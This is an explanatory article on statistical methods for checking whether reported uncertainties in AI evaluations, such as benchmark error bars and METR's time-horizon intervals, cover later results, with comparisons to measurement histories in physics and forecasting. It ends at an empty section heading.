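# How often reported uncertainties in machine learning fail to cover later findings, and how far to widen them

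## What a reported uncertainty promises

A reported uncertainty is a statement of how far an estimate may lie from the truth. It can be an error bar on a chart, a figure after a plus-or-minus sign or a range of dates. The standard guidance in the science of measurement is the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), which defines measurement uncertainty as the doubt about the true value that remains after the measurement. Physicists have compared reported uncertainties with later measurements for decades, and have often found the uncertainties too small. The same comparison is possible in machine learning.

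A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score AI models, usually by the share a model gets right. A scaling law is a formula fitted to small training runs to predict how error falls as model size, data or computing power grows. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. A capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by some date, or of when they will reach some level, often with a range.

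Benchmark scores are the simplest of these to work with, so the basic ideas come first in that setting.

### One score on 500 questions

Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, a score of 80%. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, treats a run like this as an experiment that gives a noisy estimate of some underlying quantity. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, defines that quantity by supposing that the questions are drawn at random from an infinite pool of similar questions. The true value is the average score the model would get over the whole pool. A different draw of 500 questions would have been slightly easier or harder, and the score would have changed.

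The standard error is the expected size of that random movement. For questions marked right or wrong, the formula is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score and n the number of questions. Here that is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, because 95% of a normal (bell-shaped) curve lies within that distance of its centre. That makes ±3.5 points, so the interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%.

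The 95% describes the method, not this particular interval. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that if people compute such intervals repeatedly in valid applications, 95% of the intervals will on average contain the true value. The range from 76.5% to 83.5% either contains the true value or does not. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the value they were meant to contain. People often misread confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found misunderstandings in every population that researchers had investigated, including people with long experience.

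Coverage is a frequency, so an auditor can measure it by counting, given enough intervals and a later finding to compare with each. A later finding that falls outside the earlier interval is a breach, and a single breach is weak evidence of anything.

### Errors that more questions do not shrink

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so quadrupling the questions to 2,000 would halve it to 0.9 points. Adding questions helps because random sampling errors go in both directions and partly cancel. It doesn't reduce an error that shifts every result in the same direction.

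Colclough (1987), in *Two Theories of Experimental Error*, sorts errors by how they would behave if someone repeated the experiment many times. An error may stay constant, vary randomly around zero, vary randomly around some other value, or vary non-randomly, such as by drifting steadily. Averaging removes only random variation around zero. A constant error shifts every result by the same amount, so comparing the results cannot reveal it, and the experimenter has to find it another way. The part that averages away is usually called random error, and the constant part is called systematic error.

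When some of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, adding questions can narrow the interval but worsen its coverage. Suppose a model's true score is 80%, but 4% of the keys are wrong and the model gets no credit on those questions. Its expected score is then 76.8%. With 500 questions, the interval is about ±3.7 points and contains the true 80% roughly 60% of the time. With 50,000 questions and the same share of wrong keys, the interval shrinks to ±0.4 points around 76.8% and practically never contains 80%.

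Whether an error shrinks depends on what the tester collects more of. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks in several steps using tools, runs inside a harness: the software, prompts and tools through which a tester gives it the test and scores it. Some models do better in one harness than in another. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied this on 22 agent benchmarks. They define the reliability of a model ranking as the share of variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between models, on a scale from 0 to 1. As the number of tasks grows without limit, reliability rises only to

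σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA/n_A)

where σ²_M is the variance between models, σ²_MA the variance from particular models suiting particular harnesses, and n_A the number of harnesses. The number of tasks has dropped out. On nine of the benchmarks, where testers had used only two or three harnesses each, infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097. More harnesses would shrink the remaining error, so it is systematic with respect to tasks and random with respect to harnesses.

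### Covering the truth and covering the next result

Auditors rarely see the true value. They have a later result with its own error, so 95% confidence intervals contain fewer than 95% of later results even when nothing has gone wrong.

If the model that scored 80% is tested again on 500 fresh questions from the same pool, each score has a standard error of 1.8 points. The errors are independent, so their variances add, and the difference between the two scores has a standard error of √2 × 1.8 = 2.5 points. The first interval extends 3.5 points on either side of the first score, which is 1.96/√2 = 1.39 standard errors of the difference. A normal variable stays within 1.39 standard errors of its mean about 83% of the time, so the second score falls outside the first interval about 17% of the time even when the reported uncertainty is correct.

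*Understanding Replication* (Cumming, 2006) gives 83.4%, or about five in six, as the more exact share of repeat results that fall inside a 95% interval. Error bars of one standard error catch the next result only about 52% of the time. Cumming and two colleagues had earlier asked researchers who had published in leading journals of psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine to mark where repeat results might plausibly fall. Most appeared to believe that a 95% interval catches about 95% of repeats. Anyone who audits old intervals with that belief will expect 5% of later results to fall outside them, find about 17%, and wrongly conclude that sound work was overconfident.

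A range meant to contain a future observation is a prediction interval, and it has to allow for both errors. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, derive one for studies of unequal size. For a benchmark score with a large first test it comes to about

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

with n₁ questions in the first test and n₂ in the second. For two tests of 500 questions the half-width is 5.0 points instead of 3.5. A small second test changes the picture a great deal. In the table, the middle column comes from Spence and Stanley's simulations, with 50,000 trials for each pair of sizes. The right-hand column applies the formula to the 80% score.

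| Size of second test (first test: 500) | Later results inside the first 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval around a score of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32.9% | ±16.1 points |
| 50 | 45.0% | ±11.6 points |
| 100 | 57.5% | ±8.6 points |
| 250 | 74.3% | ±6.1 points |
| 500 | 83.6% | ±5.0 points |

If the sizes are reversed, with 25 in the first test and 500 in the second, the first interval contains 94.6% of later results, because the larger second test's result is usually close to the true value. The 17% rate of misses expected by chance therefore applies to two tests of equal size. An auditor who applies it to other pairs will expect too many misses when the second test is larger and too few when it is smaller.

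The 83% figure assumes fresh questions, but people who repeat a benchmark usually run the same questions again. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently on different occasions. Only prediction noise makes reruns differ, so a model that always gives the same answers will never score outside its first interval on a rerun. In an example of Miller's, a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, and prediction noise makes up two-thirds of the variance. About 91% of reruns would then land inside the first interval. Allowing for 17% of reruns to fall outside it is therefore too lenient, by an amount that depends on the model and the benchmark.

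Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) name the two targets in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of this work, the usual interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

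Capability forecasts need no such conversion. A 90% range of dates for an event refers to the event itself, so it is already a prediction interval and should contain the outcome 90% of the time. An interval around a fitted scaling-law curve, however, leaves out the noise in the next model's score. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compares scaling-law predictions with the score of the final checkpoint (saved copy) of a 13-billion-parameter model. Scores still vary between the last few checkpoints, and the paper's hypothesis is that this variation limits how small the prediction error can be, even with a perfect formula.

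### Five ways to land outside

A later finding can fall outside an earlier interval because of chance, systematic error, a mistake, selection of the best result, or a change in what the later test measures. The miss alone does not show which of these caused it. It helps to ask whether the people who reported the interval claimed to account for each cause.

A reported uncertainty is meant to account for chance, so chance alone should put later results outside the interval at a known rate. That rate depends on the sample sizes of the original test and the repeat, and only misses beyond it need another explanation. Sometimes the excess is clear. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, only 42 of 97 repeats of positive effects (43%) fell inside the original 95% interval. The original experiments had smaller samples than the repeats, so chance alone should have left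 more than 83% inside.

Whether a reported uncertainty is meant to cover systematic error varies by field. JCGM tells laboratories to include every source that contributes meaningfully to the uncertainty, so a physicist's stated error is normally meant to cover the systematic errors the physicist could think of. The standard error of a benchmark score covers the sampling of questions and the randomness in the answers, but not mistakes in the answer key or problems with the test harness. Confidence intervals also depend on a statistical model that is itself uncertain, which is why Greenland and colleagues call them "only a best-case measure" of uncertainty. If a later finding falls outside a benchmark's error bar because of a bad answer key, the error bar hasn't failed at what it was meant to cover, but a reader who took it for the whole uncertainty is misled just as badly as if it had.

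Reported intervals are not meant to cover plain mistakes. Many mistakes are harmless, such as the one in Spence and Stanley's worked example, which gives the mean as 98.50 and, a few lines later, as 98.59. A mistake in the error bar itself does more damage. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Answers about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, so the questions give less information than the same number of independent questions would. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points for one model when ignoring this and 1.34 when allowing for it. A 95% interval calculated from the smaller figure would contain the true value about 48% of the time.

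Selection is harder to see, because every number in the report can be correct. Suppose a developer tests ten variants of a model, each with a true score of 80%, on separate draws of 500 questions and publishes only the best result. That result will average 82.8%, and its 95% interval will contain the true 80% only about 78% of the time. If someone else repeats the test on the winning variant, the new score will fall outside the interval more than a third of the time, nearly always below it. The interval formula assumes that nobody chose the test for its result. Greenland and colleagues write that selective reporting "renders false even the limited ideal meanings" of confidence intervals. Readers cannot correct for selection without knowing how many attempts went unpublished.

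The remaining possibility is that the later test measures a different quantity. The developer may have updated the model behind the same name, or the benchmark's maintainers may have replaced some questions. Both results can then be right, because the earlier interval was for a different quantity. Whether a discrepancy reflects a change of quantity or a systematic error depends on what the original authors said they were measuring. If they reported a model's score in a particular harness, a new harness changes the quantity, but if they reported the score as the model's ability, the effect of their harness was a systematic error from the start. The two claims can differ greatly in reliability. Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of fixed pairs of model and harness, and of 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the models themselves. An auditor should use the authors'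 wording to decide which claim they made, preferably before looking at the later result, because almost any result outside the interval can be excused afterwards by saying that they were measuring something else.

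## How to score old intervals against later results

In January 2026, METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models it had already measured. For seven of them, it published the old and new values side by side, each with a 95% confidence interval, in a table small enough to check by hand.

The auditor first decides what quantity the old result was about, then pairs that result with a later one and chooses a scale for comparing them. The auditor then divides the gap between the two results by the stated uncertainty to get the normalised deviation, z. After calculating z for every pair, the auditor can count how many later results fall outside the old intervals, compare the overall scatter of z with the scatter the intervals imply, and examine the largest deviations separately.

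### Settling the quantity and pairing the results

A time horizon is defined only relative to a collection of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, model tasks as draws from a distribution. Each AI has a curve showing its average chance of success on tasks that take a human a given time, and its 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half. Tasks from another distribution would give the same AI a different curve and time horizon.

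METR estimates the curve from a suite of software tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues calculated the intervals in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) by randomly resampling the data 10,000 times, drawing first families of similar tasks, then tasks, then individual attempts. The interval shows how much the estimate varies across these resamples, so it accounts for a different sample of tasks from the same pool but not for tasks from a different pool.

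In January METR added 73 tasks to its suite and removed 15, taking the total from 170 to 228, and revised 53 of those it kept. It also switched its test harness from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and accepts a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". Strictly, then, the old intervals were for a different quantity. But people quote a time horizon as a measure of a model's general ability on software tasks, and the re-estimation is a fair test of that claim.

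The rule for choosing pairs must not depend on how the later results came out. METR had old estimates for 33 models and says it left out 19 because some were no longer public, some needed large changes to their tool set-up, and some were far behind the best models when released. None of these reasons depends on the new values. METR's table also lists five models with an old value but no new one. An auditor should record them as not retested instead of deleting them.

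The old interval should be the one readers saw at the time. METR has given the upper limit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as 1,225, 1,268 and 1,285 minutes in different places, all for the same estimate of 289 minutes. Differences of that size rarely matter, but an auditor who has already seen the later result can sometimes choose a version that covers it over one that doesn't.

### Choosing a scale

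Errors in time horizons are naturally expressed as ratios, so they call for a logarithmic scale, on which equal ratios are equal distances. One of the time-horizon paper's lead authors, writing for METR, puts the usual error bars at about a factor of two in each direction. The old interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. If the error were treated as symmetric in minutes, the standard error would be 295 minutes and the 95% range around the estimate would extend below zero.

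Logarithms also suit computing power, costs and most other quantities that vary by large factors. Dates and mid-range benchmark scores can stay as they are. For scores close to 0% or 100%, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer works better.

Dividing an interval's half-width by a constant gives a standard error. For a normal distribution, the constant is 1.96 for a 95% interval, 1.64 for 90%, 1.28 for 80% and 0.67 for 50%. Many intervals remain lopsided even on a logarithmic scale. The one for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, extends by a factor of 2.6 downwards and 4.4 upwards. In *Not Normal*, a study of 41,000 scientific measurements, Bailey (2016) follows the common rule of using the side of each interval that faces the other result. If one laboratory reports 80 with errors of +3 and −2, and another reports 100 with +5 and −4, the relevant errors are 3 and 4.

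Averaging the two sides of an interval can give the wrong result. Suppose a later test had put Claude Opus 4.5 at 1,000 minutes, which is inside the old interval. The deviation is 1.65 standard errors when calculated from the side facing the new value, but 1.99 when calculated from the average of the two sides, which would make the new value appear to fall outside the interval.

### Two ways to compute z

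Write x₁ and u₁ for the earlier result and its standard error, and x₂ and u₂ for the later ones. When the later value is far more precise than the earlier one, the old uncertainty alone will do:

z_old = (x₂ − x₁)/u₁

When both results are uncertain and independent, their variances add:

z_both = (x₂ − x₁)/√(u₁² + u₂²)

Physicists call this adding the uncertainties in quadrature. Bailey uses this version and ignores the sign, but the sign is worth keeping because it can reveal a drift. When u₂ is at most a third of u₁, z_old is good enough because the two versions differ by about 5% or less. z_old is also the natural choice for a forecast whose outcome is now known.

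OpenAI's GPT-4 1106, the November 2023 version of GPT-4, went from 8.5 minutes, with an interval of 4.0 to 16.1, to 3.6 minutes, with an interval of 1.6 to 7.5. The new value is lower, so the facing sides are the old lower one and the new upper one:

- u₁ = ln(8.5/4.0)/1.96 = 0.385
- u₂ = ln(7.5/3.6)/1.96 = 0.374
- x₂ − x₁ = ln(3.6/8.5) = −0.859

These give z_old = −2.2 and z_both = −1.6. Because z_old is beyond ±1.96, the new value lies outside the old 95% interval. But the new value is about as uncertain as the old one, and two independent results with these errors would differ by at least this much about 11% of the time.

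The same arithmetic for all seven models gives the following, with times in minutes.

| Model | Old value | New value | Old 95% interval | New 95% interval | z_old | z_both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 2.5 to 10.3 | 1.6 to 6.9 | −1.10 | −0.83 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 4.0 to 16.1 | 1.6 to 7.5 | −2.23 | −1.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | 28 to 94 | 32 to 106 | +0.26 | +0.17 |
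| o3 | 94 | 121 | 48 to 165 | 74 to 201 | +0.88 | +0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 44 to 144 | 58 to 170 | +0.61 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 68 to 281 | 117 to 480 | +1.21 | +0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 110 to 1,268 | 170 to 729 | +0.14 | +0.12 |

These values are no longer METR's latest. In March 2026, METR corrected a fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20% (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since reported newer measurements. Both columns of the January table predate the correction. Comparing an old value with one from after March would mix the effect of the correction with that of the new tasks.

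### Counting breaches

One of the seven later results falls outside the old 95% interval, a breach rate of 14%. Let r be u₂/u₁, the later result's standard uncertainty divided by the old one's. The probability of a breach by chance alone is then the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.96/√(1 + r²) in absolute value. This is 5% when the later value is exact, 8% when r is one half, 17% when r is 1 and 38% when r is 2. Calculating this probability for each model and adding the results gives 1.0 expected breaches, if the old and new results are independent.

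The count matches expectation, but seven cases are too few to test the intervals well. With one breach in seven independent cases, the standard exact 95% confidence interval for the breach rate runs from 0.4% to 58%. One breach in seven would be unsurprising even if METR's intervals were far too wide or far too narrow.

The new value for GPT-4 1106 is also only just below the old interval. METR treats the human completion time of each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in those times and found that the intervals widened by 14%. Widening the GPT-4 1106 interval by that much on the logarithmic scale moves its lower limit from 4.0 minutes to 3.6, the same as the new value.

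Another common measure is the surprise index, the share of later values that fall outside a stated 98% range. It should be 2% if the later values are close to exact. If a source gives only 95% limits, multiplying the half-width by 2.33/1.96 gives a 98% range, assuming a normal distribution. This puts the lower limit for GPT-4 1106 at 3.5 minutes, and none of the seven models then has a later value outside its range. That is only weak evidence that the ranges are wide enough, because even with a true surprise rate of 10%, seven independent cases would produce no surprises almost half the time.

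### The Birge ratio and the tail

A count of breaches treats a near miss and a wild one alike. The Birge ratio uses the size of every deviation. For N results on one quantity, with a weighted mean x̄ that gives more precise results more weight, it is

R = √(χ²/(N − 1)), where χ² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/uᵢ²

With only two results, χ² reduces to the square of z_both. Pooling k separate pairs therefore gives

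R = √(Σz_both²/k)

If the stated uncertainties are right and the pairs are independent, R should be close to 1. A ratio of 2 means that results scatter twice as widely as their uncertainties imply. Medical reviews usually report a related figure, I², which Bailey defines as 1 − (N − 1)/χ². The Birge ratio is then R = 1/√(1 − I²), so an I² of 50% corresponds to an R of 1.41.

For METR's seven pairs, the squares add up to 4.75 and R is 0.82. If the uncertainties were correct, R for seven independent pairs would fall between 0.49 and 1.51 in 95% of audits, so 0.82 is consistent with correct uncertainties.

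A high ratio can arise in two ways. Suppose an auditor has 20 pairs and R is 1.5. Every deviation may be about 1.5 because all the intervals are somewhat too narrow, or 19 deviations may be about 1 and the last 5.1 because one team made a serious mistake. Multiplying every interval by 1.5 would fix the first problem. In the second case, it would make the 19 sound intervals needlessly wide and still leave the bad one far from covering the later result.

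The largest deviations need a separate look because a normal curve and a heavy-tailed one are hard to tell apart when |z| is between 1 and 2 but differ greatly beyond 3. Under the normal curve, |z| exceeds 2 in 4.6% of cases, 3 in 0.27% and 5 in about six cases per ten million. For a Student-t distribution with ν = 2, which has a heavy tail, Bailey lists 18%, 9.5% and 3.8%. In 30 independent cases, the chance of at least one deviation beyond 3 is 8% under the normal curve and 95% under the heavy-tailed one. METR's seven pairs contain nothing beyond 1.6, but they are too few to tell which curve fits.

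### When both tests share tasks

The old and new results were not independent, though everything above assumed they were. METR kept 155 of its original 170 tasks, and a model that did well on those tasks before probably did well on them again, so some of the agreement between old and new values came from reusing tasks. METR similarly notes that the intervals for its growth trend describe what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the new set overlaps heavily with the old.

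When two results have covariance cov, Bailey gives the denominator of z_both as √(u₁² + u₂² − 2cov), so positive covariance raises z. Papers rarely report the covariance, but a rough estimate is possible here. For two averages over overlapping sets of equally weighted tasks, the correlation is the number of shared tasks divided by the square root of the product of the set sizes, which is 155/√(170 × 228) = 0.79. If the 53 revised tasks count as new, only 102 are shared and the correlation is 0.52. Both figures are approximate because METR weights tasks unequally and fits a curve instead of taking an average.

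| Assumed correlation between old and new results | z_both for GPT-4 1106 | Birge ratio | Expected breaches in seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.6 | 0.82 | 1.0 |
| 0.52 | −2.3 | 1.18 | 0.3 |
| 0.79 | −3.5 | 1.77 | 0.03 |

After accounting for the overlap, the results moved more than expected if METR had drawn the new tasks from the old pool. Chance could easily explain the excess if the correlation is 0.52, but probably not if it is 0.79. The higher correlation would fit METR's own view that the mix of difficulty changed.

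### A trend can move while the intervals hold

The signs of the deviations show a pattern that the counts miss. Both versions of GPT-4 went down and all five newer models went up, which shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time for time horizons since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Six of the seven individual results still stayed inside their old intervals, and the seven values of z_both average −0.02 because the rises and falls nearly cancel.

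METR's other published values show the same pattern. They add old and new point estimates for the remaining seven re-estimated models, mostly rounded to the minute. All seven came out in 2024, and all seven went down:

- GPT-4 Turbo: 7 minutes to 3
- Claude 3 Opus: 6 to 4
- GPT-4o: 9 to 6
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original version: 19 to 11
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, later version: 30 to 20
- o1-preview: 22 to 19
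- o1: 41 to 38

The time horizons of all nine models from before 2025 fell, and those of all five later models rose. Random choice of tasks doesn't easily explain this split, because it would have moved all 14 in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues note that errors are highly correlated between models, since an easy draw of tasks raises every model's time horizon and a hard draw lowers them all.

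One of these extra models, GPT-4 Turbo, may be a second breach. Its estimate fell by a factor of about 2.3, while the old intervals for the two GPT-4 versions in METR's table extended below their estimates by factors of 2.1 and 2.2. Because of rounding, the true factor for GPT-4 Turbo could be anywhere from 1.9 to 3. An auditor could settle this by recomputing GPT-4 Turbo's interval from the underlying data, which METR has released.

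The large percentage drops for older models may overstate the change in what METR measured. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AIs and found that difficulty hardly rises with the time humans need between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a small change in a model's success rate produces a large change in its time horizon. Equal percentage changes in time horizon therefore don't correspond to equal changes in ability, and using a logarithmic scale doesn't fix this.

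### The same tasks in two harnesses

METR also checked how much of the movement came from the change of harness by comparing five models on the original tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect. From Vivaria to Inspect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest percentage rise, from 122 minutes to 164, and GPT-4o had the largest percentage fall, from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 56 minutes to 59, o3 from 94 to 78, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 270. Each model's Inspect value was inside that model's Vivaria interval.

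The old interval is too lenient a standard here, as it is for any rerun on the same questions. METR acknowledges this and ran a paired test, which compares each model's two scores task by task so that differences in task difficulty cancel. In that test, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria. The z_both for GPT-4o is only −0.8, so an auditor relying on the published intervals would have missed the difference between its two scores.

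METR concludes that the harness accounts for a relatively small share of the January changes. On the new tasks, three models got nearly the same time horizons in both harnesses: 6 and 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 116 and 119 for o3. But the effects of changing the harness and changing the tasks can overlap. Either change alone reduced GPT-4o's time horizon from 9 minutes to 6, and both together reduced it to 5.

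### Faults that spoil the count

The most common way to get a breach rate wrong is to start from failures that people remember. An auditor who had heard only about GPT-4 1106 would report that METR's intervals missed every time. Hand-picked cases can show how an estimate fails but not how often, because they have no denominator. To measure a rate, the auditor has to define the set of cases first, for example as every model in a published table, and then score all of them.

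Cleaning the data can bias the rate in the opposite direction. Bailey kept results that researchers later retracted or amended, because they were the best available when published. He also used earlier editions of a standard particle-physics review to recover values that newer editions had dropped. An earlier study of particle measurements had excluded the 20% of data that disagreed most, which removed much of the tail the study was meant to examine.

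Dependence between cases is a subtler problem. METR tested its seven models on the same tasks, so they count for fewer than seven independent cases, and even the range from 0.4% to 58% is too narrow. Bailey excluded measurements that obviously depended on others and took at most three analyses from any one medical review. Bailey also limited the weight of quantities with many measurements, so the 45 pairs formed by ten results on one quantity have a total weight of ten. A similar rule for benchmarks would cap how many models from one test suite are counted.

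An error bar without a stated confidence level may be one standard error or a 95% interval, and mistaking one for the other changes z by a factor of about two. Conventions vary even within a paper. Kwa and colleagues give a 95% interval for the doubling time but an 80% interval for the date when AI systems will reach a one-month time horizon. In one of their charts, boxes cover the middle 50% and whiskers cover the middle 80%. If the source doesn't state the level and the method doesn't reveal it, the auditor should leave z blank, or compute it under both readings and report a verdict only if both give the same one.

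### Recording each comparison

A table with one row per case keeps the evidence visible. Each row should give the original interval and its confidence level, the later value, z where it can be calculated, whether there was a breach, and what had changed between the two results. The rows below use z_both for z, but a forecast with a known outcome would use z_old.

| Case | Interval | Later value | z | Breach? | What had changed |
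|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 1106 | 4.0–16.1 min (95%) | 3.6 min | −1.6 | Yes | Tasks and harness |
| GPT-4 0314 | 2.5–10.3 min (95%) | 3.5 min | −0.8 | No | Tasks only |
| GPT-4o | 4.2–18.1 min (95%) | 6.0 min | −0.8 | No | Harness only |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Not in METR's table | About 3 min | – | Undecided | Tasks and harness |
| Grok 4 | 48–235 min (95%) | None | – | Not retested | – |

The breach rate should include only rows with a yes or a no, and the number of other rows should appear beside it. The last column matters because breaches after a change of harness and breaches on fresh questions are evidence about different kinds of error, and pooling them would make those errors hard to tell apart.

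Some later results give only an upper or lower limit. METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the January suite. If a later test shows only that a model's time horizon is above 16 hours, z can't be calculated. An old interval that ended at 10 hours still counts as a miss, but one that ended at 20 hours remains undecided.

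## How often measurements in physics and medicine missed

Seven time horizons are too few to show whether stated uncertainties usually cover later findings. Researchers in physics and medicine have measured the same quantities many times, usually publishing an uncertainty each time, which allows thousands of comparisons. Results differ by more than one standard error only somewhat more often than the stated uncertainties imply. But differences of more than five standard errors, which should almost never happen, occur in 2% to 12% of comparisons in the main fields of the largest study.

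### Constants of nature

A laboratory that relies on its own repeat readings can easily understate its error, because those readings cannot reveal a systematic error. Youden noted in *Systematic errors in physical constants* (1961) that physicists often based their reported error on such readings, made under carefully controlled conditions.

A list that Youden published in 1972 gives 15 values for the astronomical unit, roughly the distance from the Earth to the Sun, that astronomers published between 1895 and 1961. Each value after the first fell outside the range stated for the one before it. Youden chose this quantity as an illustration, so the 14 misses cannot be used to estimate how often measurements miss in general.

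In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff reviewed past measurements of fundamental constants, such as the speed of light, and scored them with the surprise index, the percentage of true values that fall outside the 98% confidence intervals. The index should be 2%. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, estimated it at about 10% to 40% for physical measurements.

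That record is not clearly better than people's record when they estimate from judgement. Hammitt and Shlyakhter summarise experiments in which experts and lay people gave ranges for checkable quantities. Typically, 20% to 45% of the true values fell outside ranges meant to have a 98% chance of containing them, and 55% to 75% fell outside ranges meant to have a 50% chance. Some experts do much better. Weather forecasters' rain probabilities and temperature forecasts have been well calibrated, which Hammitt and Shlyakhter attribute to practice on many similar events with rapid feedback. Physicians' estimates of patients' chances of survival have also been reasonably accurate.

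Recent results can agree with one another and still be inaccurate. Between 1935 and 1941, measurements of the speed of light converged on a value 17 km/s below the modern one, so comparing them only with one another would have given little reason to suspect an error.

Committees also combine the best available measurements into recommended values, work that Raymond Birge, for whom the Birge ratio is named, began in 1929. These values have also shifted by several times their standard errors. In 1963 the recommended value for the inverse of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, was 137.0388 with a standard error of 0.0006. The 1969 value was 137.0360, lower by 4.6 of the 1963 standard errors. The recommended value of the constant moved again between 2006 and 2010, by 6.5 standard errors, which Bailey attributes to a mistake in a theoretical calculation.

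Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, plots the recommended values of Planck's constant since 1941. The values converge and their uncertainties shrink, but several times the error bars of successive values do not overlap. Chance could explain some of these gaps. Even when uncertainties are stated correctly, the one-standard-error bars of two independent results fail to overlap 16% of the time if the uncertainties are equal, and close to 32% of the time if one result is much more precise than the other. Grégis offers the plot as a qualitative illustration and does not test the discrepancies statistically.

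Physicists disagree about how much such jumps matter. Grégis describes a long argument over whether an uncertainty should be wide enough to be safe or narrow enough to reveal disagreements. Some of the people who produce the recommended values regard them as temporary and expect accuracy to come from correcting errors over time. That policy is reasonable for physics, but it does little to help someone who has to rely on the current value.

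The published record can also look more consistent than the original measurements were. Europhysics News (1987) reports that the 1986 adjustment of the constants began with 35 observations and a Birge ratio of 1.89. The team then deleted 11 observations of very low weight and two older ones that were somewhat discrepant for their claimed precision. Anyone who audited only the remaining 22 would underestimate how much the original 35 disagreed.

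### Old measurements against much better ones

*An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter, 1994) uses whole databases of measurements instead of single histories. For each quantity, it compares the earliest measurement with the most recent one by calculating z_old. The new standard error had to be at most a quarter of the old one, so that the new value could be treated as the true value.

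For example, the recommended value of the electron's mass in 1961 was 0.510976 MeV/c², with a standard error of 0.000007. By 1990 it was 0.51099906, with an error about fifty times smaller. The 1961 value was therefore off by 3.3 times its stated standard error.

Shlyakhter had 79 pairs of old and new values for the masses and lifetimes of elementary particles, 185 for the magnetic moments of atomic nuclei and 76 for neutron scattering lengths, which describe how strongly nuclei scatter neutrons. Depending on the data set, 15% to 30% of the new values were more than two old standard errors from the old value, compared with about 5% expected under a normal distribution. About 5% were more than four standard errors away, which Shlyakhter puts at about 700 times the share expected under a normal distribution.

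Specialists made these measurements at the limits of their instruments, so routine work might have a different record. Shlyakhter was able to check this in one case, using soil samples from a former uranium plant in Fernald, Ohio. Lawyers had asked for the samples to be measured again to establish whether the original measurements would stand up in court. Across about 200 pairs of measurements on the same samples, covering three uranium isotopes, the distribution of deviations was similar to the one from nuclear physics.

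Population and energy forecasts did worse. The United Nations' 1973 projections for 1985 gave high, medium and low figures for 164 countries. Shlyakhter treated the span from low to high as a 68% range, and noted that assuming a higher percentage would have made the forecasts look worse. A similar analysis covered nearly 400 projections of 1990 American energy demand that the US Department of Energy made in 1983, 1985 and 1987. The later projections were closer to the outcome, but their ranges were also narrower, so the errors were about as large relative to those ranges as before.

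To describe these results, Shlyakhter assumed that each error follows a normal curve whose true standard error is t times the stated one. The factor t varies from case to case. Its values start at 1 and follow the upper half of a bell curve of width u, so a larger u means more overconfidence. The physical measurements fit a u of about 1, which puts about 25% of outcomes more than two stated standard errors from the estimate. The population and energy projections fit a u of about 3, which puts almost half that far away. Shlyakhter proposed widening the uncertainties of new estimates according to the u of similar old ones. Because t cannot fall below 1, the model does not allow for overstated uncertainties, so Hammitt and Shlyakhter suggest trying versions that do.

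### Forty-one thousand measurements

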